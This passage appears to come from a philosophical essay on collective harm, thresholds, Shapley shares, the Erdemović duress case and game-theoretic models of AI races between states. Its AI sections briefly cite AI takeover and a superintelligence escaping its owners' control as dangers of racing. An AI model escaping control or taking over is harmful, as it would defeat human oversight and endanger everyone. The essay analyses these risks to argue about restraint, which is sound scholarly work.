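The size of the crate does not matter, because a larger crate makes the chance smaller and the effect larger in the same proportion. *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011), on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, gives the general version as 1/N × N. Alastair Norcross had made the same argument with larger numbers. If the chicken industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and each eats 25 a year, one person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. The expected number spared is 25, the same number the person would have eaten.

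Let H(n) be the harm when n people act, with H(0) = 0. The nth person to act adds H(n) − H(n − 1). If N people act, these amounts sum to the total harm, H(N), so the average is H(N)/N. Most of the amounts may be zero, but then the others must be larger than average. Someone who is equally likely to be at any of the N positions in the order can therefore expect to add H(N)/N.

Kagan extended the threshold reply to imperceptible effects. If enough turns of a dial take a person from comfort to agony, he argued, there must be some turn at which the person would report feeling worse, and that turn is a threshold like the butcher's. Julia Nefsky objected, in a response published the same year, that this does not follow. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing enough grains does. Pain may likewise get worse without any single turn making it worse,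 in which case there is no threshold that anyone has a chance of crossing. Parfit could avoid her objection by holding that each turn does make the pain slightly worse, even though the victim can't notice it. But then the torturers act wrongly because each turn adds some pain, and the threshold reply isn't needed.

### When the threshold has already been passed

The phrase "equally likely" matters a great deal in Kagan's calculation. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, shows why with the example of Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of each month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest as fuel for his neighbour's stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, so crossing that threshold would add 5,000 shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer should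 have a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing it, and so an expected effect of one shirt.

But a buyer who knows Richard's sales figures can tell the chance is far smaller. Suppose monthly sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, which fits his record. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about 1 in 80 billion, so the expected effect of one purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. The error can also go the other way. If average sales rose to 18,000 with the same standard deviation, each purchase would have an expected effect of about four shirts.

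Budolfson argues that real supply chains for meat also have enough waste and slack to keep the expected effect of one purchase well below the average effect per purchase. Norcross replies by defending the original estimates and arguing that even considerably different ones would not justify buying the meat. How much effect a customer has is largely an empirical question about shops and farms, which Kagan's formula cannot settle. Budolfson adds a philosophical worry that does not depend on the answer. If purchases are judged by their expected effects, farmers could make it innocent to buy their chickens by deliberately wasting so many that no single purchase could affect production, even though this would cause more suffering.

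The reply fails completely when people know that the threshold has been passed. Imagine ten factories beside a lake. Waste from any one of them would kill all the fish, a harm of 100 units, and each factory saves 5 units by dumping. A factory that dumps makes a difference only if none of the other nine do. By Kagan's reasoning, it should therefore hold back if the chance that the others all hold back is more than 5 per cent.

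| Chance that each of the other nine holds back | Chance that all nine do | Expected harm from dumping |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 39 per cent | 39 |
| 50 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.2 |
| At least one has already dumped | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows assume that the factories decide independently. In the first row, a factory's waste will probably make no difference, but the small chance of great harm still gives the factory a strong reason to hold back. In the second, that reason is far too weak to outweigh the saving. In the third, the factory has no such reason, because there is no chance that its waste will make a difference.

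In "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017), Nefsky offers another explanation of why people should do their part. She argues that an act can help bring about a good result even if it makes no difference by itself, as long as the result could still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. This explains why someone should add a pint to a half-empty water-cart even if none of the men will notice. But the argument doesn't apply once the outcome is settled. When one factory has already killed the fish, another cannot help save them by holding back, and a scientist whose replacement is certain cannot help prevent the research by refusing to do it.

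### Dividing the harm into shares

Suppose all ten factories dump their waste and the fish die. Each factory's counterfactual difference is zero, because the harm would still have been 100 if that factory had not dumped its waste. These differences add up to zero, although the total harm is 100. If a court charged each factory only for the difference it made, no factory would have to pay for cleaning up the lake.

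Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, published a rule in 1953 that can be used to divide such a bill. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, and note how much each adds to the total when it joins. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all the possible orders of joining. In symbols, if v(S) is the harm that a group S causes and there are n participants, the share of participant i is

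φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of participants in the group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

At the lake, the first factory to join adds 100 and the other nine add nothing. Each factory comes first in a tenth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 100/10, or 10. The ten shares now add up to the whole harm. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets this condition and three others: participants who contribute in the same way get equal shares, a participant who never adds anything gets zero, and a participant's share of two harms combined is the sum of its shares of each.

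A factory deciding whether to dump needs to know how much harm it would prevent by holding back. If it alone holds back, its share falls from 10 to zero, but the harm is still 100 and the shares of the other nine rise to 11.1 each. Suppose instead that the fish die only if all ten factories dump. The last to join adds 100 and the rest add nothing, so each factory's share is again 10. But each could now prevent all of the harm by holding back, so its counterfactual difference is 100. The Shapley value is the same whether a factory can prevent all of the harm or none of it, so the factory cannot use it to decide whether to dump.

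People who judge an act by their share of what a group achieves may save fewer lives than they could. In one of Parfit's examples, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person is ready to replace any of them, and one of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people by himself. If he counts his share of the miners, he gets 25 lives for staying and ten for leaving, so he stays. But if he leaves, the fifth person takes his place and 110 people live instead of 100. Here it is true that someone else will do it if he doesn't, and he *ought* to act on that. Kagan rejects shares for the same reason. He argues that belonging to a group that does harm does not show that one's own act has any bad results.

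Shares are also a poor measure of blame. In the 1988 draft, Parfit warns against treating blame as a fixed quantity to divide up, since each of his two shooters deserves more than half the blame of a lone murderer. The Shapley value also doesn't determine who should have a share. If one factory dumps waste while nine others are ready to do so in its place, its share is 100 when only factories that acted count as participants. When the willing substitutes count too, its share falls to 10, and the other nine get shares for waste they never dumped.

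### Taking part when it changes nothing

If someone's refusal would change nothing, an objection to their taking part has to deny premise (3). The simplest way is to appeal to the victim's rights. Budolfson, who presses the inefficacy argument against consequentialists, agrees that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the assault would have been the same without the extra attacker. He thinks the inefficacy argument has more force in cases such as shopping or voting, where no individual seems to violate anyone's rights.

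*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a philosophical book chapter, rejects Parfit's view that an act can be wrong because of what a whole group of acts brings about. It suggests instead that the intentions of the people acting distinguish the wrong acts from the permissible ones. This would explain why Y is a murderer in Parfit's first poison case and a rescuer in the second. It is less helpful with Glover's scientist, who may sincerely wish that the weapons did not exist and want only the salary.

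Others point to a person's part in causing the harm. Katz argues that a buyer can be complicit in a wrong because a purchase can contribute causally to it, even when so many people contribute that the purchase makes no difference. He grants that this leaves open how much such a small contribution matters. Mattias Gunnemyr and Caroline Torpe Touborg say in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023) that people are to blame for an outcome when they cared too little about it and this lack of care caused it in the right way. On their account, a cause must be connected to its effect by a real process and must make the effect more secure, which means roughly that the effect could less easily have failed to happen. A cause can meet both conditions without being necessary for its effect. Each bullet in a firing squad can do so, since with that bullet the death no longer depends on the others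 hitting their target.

Glover considers a more personal reason for refusing, which he names after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that a lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover is suspicious of this principle because other people may suffer when someone follows it. He discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveller in South America who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he will shoot one. Glover thinks the traveller should accept, and that someone who refused in order to protect his own integrity would be too concerned with his own virtue. He adds that one can admire the character of someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think the decision wrong.

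But Glover's complaint has much less force when replacement is exact. If the traveller refuses, nineteen more people die. If a scientist refuses and an equally good substitute does the same work, the victims are no worse off than if he had accepted. He has kept his hands clean, and only he may lose by it. How much a person would lose by refusing varies enormously.

### The Erdemović case

In July 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica, Dražen Erdemović's unit shot hundreds of Muslim men and boys at a farm near Pilica. Erdemović, a 23-year-old soldier, estimated that he had killed about 70 of them. He told the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that he had refused at first, but that his superiors told him he could line up with the victims and be shot too. He pleaded guilty, and in 1996 the judges sentenced him to ten years in prison.

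On 7 October 1997 the appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress could not be a complete defence for a soldier who had killed innocent people, although it could reduce the sentence. Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, both in the majority, refused to weigh the lives on each side. They wanted international law to state plainly that soldiers may not kill innocent people, even to save themselves.

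Antonio Cassese dissented. He accepted that duress requires proportion, meaning that the person under threat must not do more harm than he avoids. This normally rules out killing an innocent person to save oneself. But if others would certainly have killed the same victims, he argued, a soldier who refuses saves nobody and dies as well. Cassese found that courts had sometimes accepted duress in such circumstances. In one Italian case after the Second World War, the court reasoned that the accused man's sacrifice would not have helped the people his squad shot. Cassese did not call for Erdemović's acquittal, but wanted a trial court to establish the facts, including whether the threat was real and immediate, whether Erdemović could have escaped it, and whether he had brought the situation on himself by joining the unit.

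So even Cassese, the judge most willing to consider the replacement claim, did not treat it as a defence by itself. In his dissent, the claim supports a defence of duress by showing how little a refusal would have achieved compared with what Erdemović would have lost. If nobody had threatened Erdemović, he would have had no defence under Cassese's rule, even if other soldiers were certain to shoot the same men. Glover's scientist can make the same replacement claim, but stands to lose a salary and is under no threat.

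The appeal judges also found that Erdemović had not properly understood the charge when he pleaded guilty, and they sent the case back. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime instead of a crime against humanity. In March 1998 a new panel of judges accepted that he had acted under duress and reduced his sentence to five years.

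## Which game a race is

At Pilica, another soldier was available whatever Erdemović decided. But competitors in a race respond to each other. Depending on the payoffs, a competitor's belief that its rival will race may be a reason to race, a reason to hold back, or no reason either way.

Changing just one payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, for both sides alike, produces a different game.

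| A's payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A races alone | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | **−5** |
| A's best response if B holds back | Race | Hold back | Race |
| A's best response if B races | Race | Race | Hold back |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so its prediction about its rival makes no difference to what it should do. A competitor that says it is racing *only* because its rival will is therefore describing a different game.

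A race may be a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can run off after a hare, leaving the others with nothing. In the table, a side that races alone now gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the technology is dangerous to whoever builds it. Each side would then rather hold back if its rival holds back, but race if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

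Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 3p on average, and racing yields 2p + 1(1 − p), which is p + 1. Restraint is better when 3p is greater than p + 1, so when p is above one half. More generally, let a be what a side gains by racing if its rival races (here 1 − 0) and b what it loses by racing if its rival holds back (here 3 − 2). Restraint pays when:

p > a/(a + b)

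The game of chicken takes its name from drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Mutual racing now gives each side −5, so a side that is certain its rival will race should hold back and take 0. Holding back is better whenever the probability that the rival will race is above one sixth. Anyone who argues "they will race, so we must" in a game of chicken has therefore drawn the wrong conclusion. But a side gains if it can convince its rival that it will race no matter what, because the rival then does best to hold back. A public vow to race may be an attempt to make the other side hold back, so it is poor evidence of what the speaker would do.

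If both changes happen together, so that racing alone yields 2 and mutual racing yields −5, each side does best by holding back, whatever the other does. Restraint is then the dominant strategy, and there is no dilemma.

### Ten agents and no substitutes

With more than two competitors, the gap between the harm an agent causes and the share it bears can be much wider. Suppose that each of ten agents can gain 3 by acting, and that each action causes harm of 10, spread evenly over all ten. An agent that acts bears only 1 of the harm it causes, and the other nine agents bear the rest. Acting therefore leaves it 2 better off whatever the others do, so acting is dominant. But if all ten act, each gains 3 and suffers 10, ending at −7 instead of the 0 it would have had if nobody had acted.

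Suppose that one of the ten stops. It gives up its gain of 3 and still suffers 9 from the others, so it drops from −7 to −9. Each of the other nine rises from −7 to −6. Nobody has replaced the agent that stopped, because the other nine were already acting and do no more than before. Its counterfactual difference is therefore the full 10 units of harm. Premise (2), that the outcome is no better if one abstains, is false, so the replacement excuse fails even though acting is individually rational. The agent can fairly complain that stopping leaves it 2 worse off while the others carry on, but this unfairness doesn't make restraint futile.

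In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why such groups fail. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not serve their common interest unless somebody compels them or rewards them separately. Small groups are more likely to succeed because each member gets a larger share of the benefit it creates. If the harm of 10 were split equally among n agents instead of ten, each agent's own action would net it 3 − 10/n. With three agents this is −0.33, so each holds back out of self-interest. With four it is +0.5, so all four act and each ends at −7.

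This is mildly encouraging for a technology that only a few companies or states can build, provided the harm falls on them. If half of it fell on the public, each of three agents would bear just 1.67 of the harm from its own action and would go ahead.

Olson also noticed that small members of a group tend to exploit large ones. Suppose that one of the ten agents bears 40 per cent of all the harm. It would suffer 4 units of harm from its own action, so it holds back. The other nine each suffer only two thirds of a unit from their own action, so they carry on, and together they do 36 units of harm to the large agent.

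Thomas Schelling, another economist, asked how many people would have to hold back together before they gained from it, even if everyone else carried on. His 1973 paper began with ice hockey players who went without helmets, though many would have accepted a rule requiring everyone to wear one. In the ten-agent example, the answer is four. If four hold back, each suffers 6 from the other six agents and ends at −6, which is better than the −7 each gets when all ten act. An agreement can therefore be worth having even if some agents don't join. But the six outsiders end at −3, and any of the four could gain 2 by breaking the agreement, so the members need some way to bind one another.

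### Jervis and the security dilemma

Fear gives states another reason to race. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), taking the term "security dilemma" from John Herz. The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Two states that want only to be secure may therefore arm against each other, and each may take the other's precautions as a sign of aggression.

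*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, treats the security dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state has an incentive to arm regardless of what others choose. Jervis used both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to analyze the security dilemma, and asked when states that would prefer restraint could safely choose it. He thought this depended on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones.

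| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms look alike** | The most dangerous case: states protect themselves by preparing to attack, and peaceful states look like aggressors | States can protect themselves without threatening others much, but may still misread one another |
| **Arms can be told apart** | Peaceful states can show what they are, and an aggressor's preparations give some warning, but attack still pays | The safest case: states can buy protection that threatens nobody |

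When defence is easier, a side loses less by holding back alone. If the payoff for holding back alone in the stag hunt rises from 0 to 0.75, that loss, a, falls from 1 to 0.25. Holding back is then the better choice whenever the rival holds back with a probability above one fifth, instead of one half.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews the disagreement over whether AI will favour attackers. Some analysts expect AI to help attackers design biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. Others think rivals would soon copy any advantage through spying. Even if Fearon is right,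 a state that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still be quick to fire in a crisis.

Telling offensive from defensive AI is harder still. A missile shield that stopped every warhead would be defensive in the ordinary sense, but it would also let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often unreliable.

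Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every mental task. They accept that military and civilian uses of AI in general are nearly indistinguishable, but argue that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other countries could easily observe. They concede that this may change if developers learn to spread the work over many sites or do it with far less computing power. And even if other countries can see the data centres, they learn only whether a state is racing, not whether it means to use the result for attack or defence, which was the distinction that concerned Jervis.

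### AI as a prisoner's dilemma

The argument that states must race to build advanced AI usually starts from the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". On this view, if only one state races, it will dominate the other, so each does better to race whatever its rival does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post that rejects this reading, quotes another advocate of racing who says that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button".

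*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formal version. It measures a state's security as

U = m − ψm′

where m is the state's own AI capability, m′ is its rival's, and ψ is a positive number for how much the rival's capability matters. Suppose that racing adds 1 to a side's capability. It then adds 1 to that side's security whatever the rival does, so racing is dominant. If both race, the security of each changes by 1 − ψ. Both are therefore worse off than under mutual restraint only if ψ is greater than 1. If ψ is 0.5, both gain by racing, and the formula by itself does not give a prisoner's dilemma.

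A more serious problem is that the formula has no term for the danger of losing control of the AI. The paper discusses that danger but assumes that states care more about relative capability, because a rival could dominate them soon, while the risk from AI itself is further off. Governments may well think this way. If they do, racing is the dominant strategy by their own reckoning, but only because that reckoning leaves out what critics of racing consider the main danger.

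### AI as a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions also make racing disastrous. If a rival's project threatened a state's survival, that state would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to defeat the armies of great powers could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Whoever controlled it could seize power at home, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

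Astral Codex Ten makes a similar complaint about people who "want to have it both ways". They dismiss the problem of controlling AI because they think AI will be an ordinary technology, then say there is no time to work on the problem because so much depends on winning the race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the formula above, restraint is the better choice if the probability that the rival holds back is more than one ninth. Even quite unreliable checks on the rival might provide that much confidence.

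They explain the low threshold by the wide gap between the two equilibria, 10 and 1, but the gap alone is not enough. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the gap would be just as wide, but the threshold would return to one half. If it were worth 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well a state would do if it raced and its rival did not. That state would still face the threat of war and of a seizure of power at home. The danger of losing control is less clear, because a state with no rival close behind could slow down.

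They also suggest that states might establish trust just by showing each other that they are rational. This is too optimistic, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium of their game. Even a perfectly rational state will race if it expects its rival to.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing, then change one payoff at a time until it becomes a stag hunt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every mental skill.

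| Payoff to each side | Advocates' view | Racing is riskier | Winning is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | **5** |
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | **3** | 3 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | **1** | 1 | 1 |

They lower the payoff for mutual racing because haste increases several dangers, including an AI takeover, deliberate misuse and a preventive war. Solving the technical problem of controlling AI would remove only some of these. They lower the payoff for racing alone because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. The leader might have to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They raise the payoff for mutual restraint because states that cooperate can share safety research and agree on rules.

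They say that racing is no longer dominant once the payoff for racing alone falls to 3. But racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. The game becomes a stag hunt only when the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, so their conclusion depends heavily on how much cooperation could achieve. With the final payoffs, restraint pays if the probability that the rival holds back is above one third. That figure is only an illustration, since they warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs. The order shows that restraint is the best response to restraint, but not how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back.

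Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if its rival will race regardless. They think that case is unrealistic, because one state's racing can persuade another that it must race too. They also note that human extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival. If mutual racing is worse for a state than holding back alone, their stag hunt becomes a game in which restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.

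In several recent models, restraint is also easier to sustain when catastrophe is more likely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) compares two simple strategies, racing and pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, both are equilibria when it is moderate, and only pacing is when it is high. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

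An essay by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes an even bleaker description of AI competition as a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. Racing can't save anyone in this case, but holding back can if there is any chance that the rival will stop. Parfit reasoned in the same way about his shooters.

### The strongest case for racing

Advocates of racing can make their case even if the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a state should race if it has good reason to put the chance of its rival holding back below a certain threshold. It might think that chance is low because it doubts that anyone could enforce a treaty, or because the rival could hide part of its programme. The lower the threshold, the more pessimistic the state has to be to justify racing, but if the threshold is above zero, enough pessimism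 would justify it.

Aschenbrenner also presents racing as a way to reduce the danger, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A developer with a rival just behind it cannot stop to fix a system that starts to behave badly without losing its lead, whereas one that is a year ahead can spend several months making the system safe. The United States could also use such a lead to get other countries to accept an international safety regime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge another argument against slowing down, which is that safety researchers may need advanced AI both to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

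Katzke and Futerman show how a government could see a grave risk in building superintelligence and still decide to race. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. If the government considers these outcomes equally bad, it will choose the 10 per cent risk. But racing could itself push the American risk above 20 per cent, or an agreement could bring the Chinese chance below 10 per cent, and either change would make restraint the better choice.

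Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan for a healthy lead would work. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable consequences. It would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Racing also leaves less time for research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Aschenbrenner's answer would be to slow down near the end, when the systems are most worth studying. That would work only if the leader recognised the right moment and still had a lead when it came.

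A lead might also be large without being decisive. Mateusz points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, yet could not impose the governments it wanted. If AI gave the United States a similar advantage over China, a much stronger opponent, the race might end in a nuclear-style stand-off that left both countries worse off than before.

### Hurrying is not the same as being in a race

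Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes between people who are racing and incentives that reward racing. She doesn't dispute that companies are building AI as fast as they can, but she questions whether going fast is good for them, even selfishly. She compares them to rival cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers. A city has little reason to want the biggest horse just because its neighbours are bringing in their own.

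The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others in order to win, and to justify giving up on agreements because rivals seem bound to go on. Both justifications require the incentives themselves to favour racing. A rival that is racing by mistake may stop once shown the mistake, but if racing is its dominant strategy, somebody has to change the payoffs.

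But even when a rival is racing by mistake, its behaviour is a good reason to race in a stag hunt and to yield in chicken. Grace's distinction therefore cannot settle what a competitor should do once it is sure that the others won't stop.

The choices that AI developers and governments face may also belong to different games. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons, though they accept that it could include one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A company might be right that it would lose by releasing its products more slowly than its competitors, but it couldn't use that excuse for skipping a safety test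 that every company would run if it expected the others to run it.

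## Whether my choice is evidence of what others choose

A private decision cannot change what rivals decide, so someone who says "they will race whatever I do" is right in one sense to treat the others' choices as fixed. But the decision can still be evidence of those choices, because people in the same position, with the same information, often reason in the same way. Someone who concludes that holding back is pointless therefore has some reason to think the others have concluded it too.

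People draw several arguments from this. They may ask what would happen if everyone reasoned like that, whether or not everyone does. They may treat their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Or they may ask what the group should do, and then do their part in it. These arguments are easy to confuse, but they lead to different advice once it is clear that the others won't hold back.

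### "What if everyone did that?"

To universalise is to do whatever would have the best results if everyone in the same position did it. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so a universaliser holds back whether or not she believes her rival will. Kant asked a related question, whether one could will that everybody act on the same principle, but his answer did not depend on good results.

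Glover complained that the answer depends on how one describes the act. An example in Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) raises a different problem. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other. The numbers give the value of each outcome for the world as a whole.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
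| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Both should clearly push. But suppose Poof won't, out of laziness or confusion. If Whiff is a universaliser, he pushes anyway, and the result is 0 instead of the 6 they would get if neither pushed. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, makes the general point that theories of this kind fail when only one person follows them.

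It is also not always best for everyone to do the same thing. In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 3 if both people push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. A common rule can still help if it randomises what each person does. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, imagines an oil trillionaire who offers twenty strangers a billion dollars on condition that exactly one of them claims it by telegram. If all of them claim it, or none does, nobody gets anything. But if each privately rolls a twenty-sided die and claims the money only if a particular number comes up, there is a 38 per cent chance that exactly one of them will claim it.

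### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought that even selfish people had a reason to cooperate if they were rational and knew the others were too. In 1983 he tested the idea on twenty friends for his column in *Scientific American*. Each had to choose once, without consulting anybody, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a pairing with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would collect $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

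Hofstadter compared the problem to arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reason alone settles whether to cooperate, all twenty players will reach the same answer, so the only possible results are $57 each if they cooperate and $19 each if they don't. A player who sees this should cooperate. Hofstadter called people "superrational" if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. He held that each should cooperate even if the others' answers are already on the table in sealed envelopes.

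Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. At least two of the six cooperated for reasons other than Hofstadter's argument. Charles Brenner, for instance, did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Scott Buresh's reasoning was closer to Hofstadter's. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and inferred that six or seven of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn more by defecting. Hofstadter replied that defecting comes out ahead in this calculation however many people cooperate, and that Buresh had forgotten that the others could do the same calculation. But he accepted that a player who thinks her choice is independent of the others' should defect.

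Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic proves less than he wanted. The two pupils will get the same answer, but they can't work it out by asking which answer would be nicest for them both. Likewise, if reason requires each player to defect, they will all defect, and $57 each was never a possible result. Schmidt-Petri argues that the symmetry of a prisoner's dilemma is enough to make two players who maximise their own payoffs behave alike, but this doesn't explain why they would both cooperate.

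Thinking alike can also destroy cooperation. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, devised a game in which twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, they all get $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. This is a stag hunt with twenty hunters. A player does better to hold back if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the other nineteen all will. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 89 per cent likely to hold back. But if the players think alike, one who notices herself wavering has evidence that the others are wavering too. That makes pushing look safer, so she wavers more. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that clever people are more prone to it. Wolf said he would push even if the others were all logicians.

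### Evidence and influence

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis uses another puzzle to answer the question of how alike two players must be for one's choice to be good enough evidence of the other's. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take or leave $1,000 that he can see in a transparent box. He also receives an opaque box, which contains a million dollars only if a reliable predictor has predicted that he will leave the thousand. Nothing he does now affects what is in the opaque box. Lewis argues that a prisoner's dilemma is two of these problems side by side. Each player can take or leave a small gain, and will get a much larger one only if the other player leaves hers. A fellow player who thinks in a similar way serves as the predictor, because one can predict what a person will do by watching a replica of that person in the same position.

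Decision theorists disagree about what to do in such cases. In evidential decision theory, the value of an act is how well things are likely to go, given that one does it, whereas in causal decision theory, its value depends only on what the act causes.

Let q be the chance that both sides choose alike, whichever choice one of them makes. With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, an evidential reasoner expects:

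- from holding back: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q
- from racing: 1q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q

Holding back is better when 6q is greater than 4, so when q, the probability that the rival makes the same choice, is above two thirds. Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the small gain divided by the large one. Here racing gains a side 1 point and its rival's restraint gains it 3, so r is one third. In Newcomb's problem r is 0.001, so taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, q must exceed five sevenths, or 71 per cent. Among his friends, 106 of the 190 possible pairs chose alike, which is 56 per cent and below that threshold.

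Two people can also agree often without either's choice being evidence of the other's. If nine people in ten race and they all decide independently, any two of them will choose alike 82 per cent of the time, but only because both usually race. One who holds back still faces a 90 per cent chance that the other will race. For her choice to be useful evidence, the other side must be more likely to hold back if she does than if she races, and with these payoffs the difference must be more than 33 percentage points.

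Evidential reasoning could also change estimates of how much a refusal achieves when someone else may step in. In the earlier example, a seller who refused to supply 100 missiles kept 20 of them out of the war on average, because a rival would supply them instead with probability 0.8. Suppose the seller refuses on principle, and this is evidence that similar firms have similar scruples. If the probability that a rival steps in, given the refusal, is only 0.5, an evidential reasoner would count the refusal as keeping 50 missiles out of the war on average.

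Lewis, a causal decision theorist, accepted that like-minded players will probably choose alike, but still thought it rational to defect, "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back yields 3p and racing yields 3p + 1. Since neither side's choice influences the other's, p is the same in both sums and racing is always one point better. By the same reasoning, a seller's refusal doesn't make a rival any less willing to sell, so the chance of a substitute stays at 0.8. In Hofstadter's own example, two distant counties usually vote alike, so the result in one is good evidence of the result in the other, but a voter who changes her mind in New Hampshire doesn't affect the vote in California.

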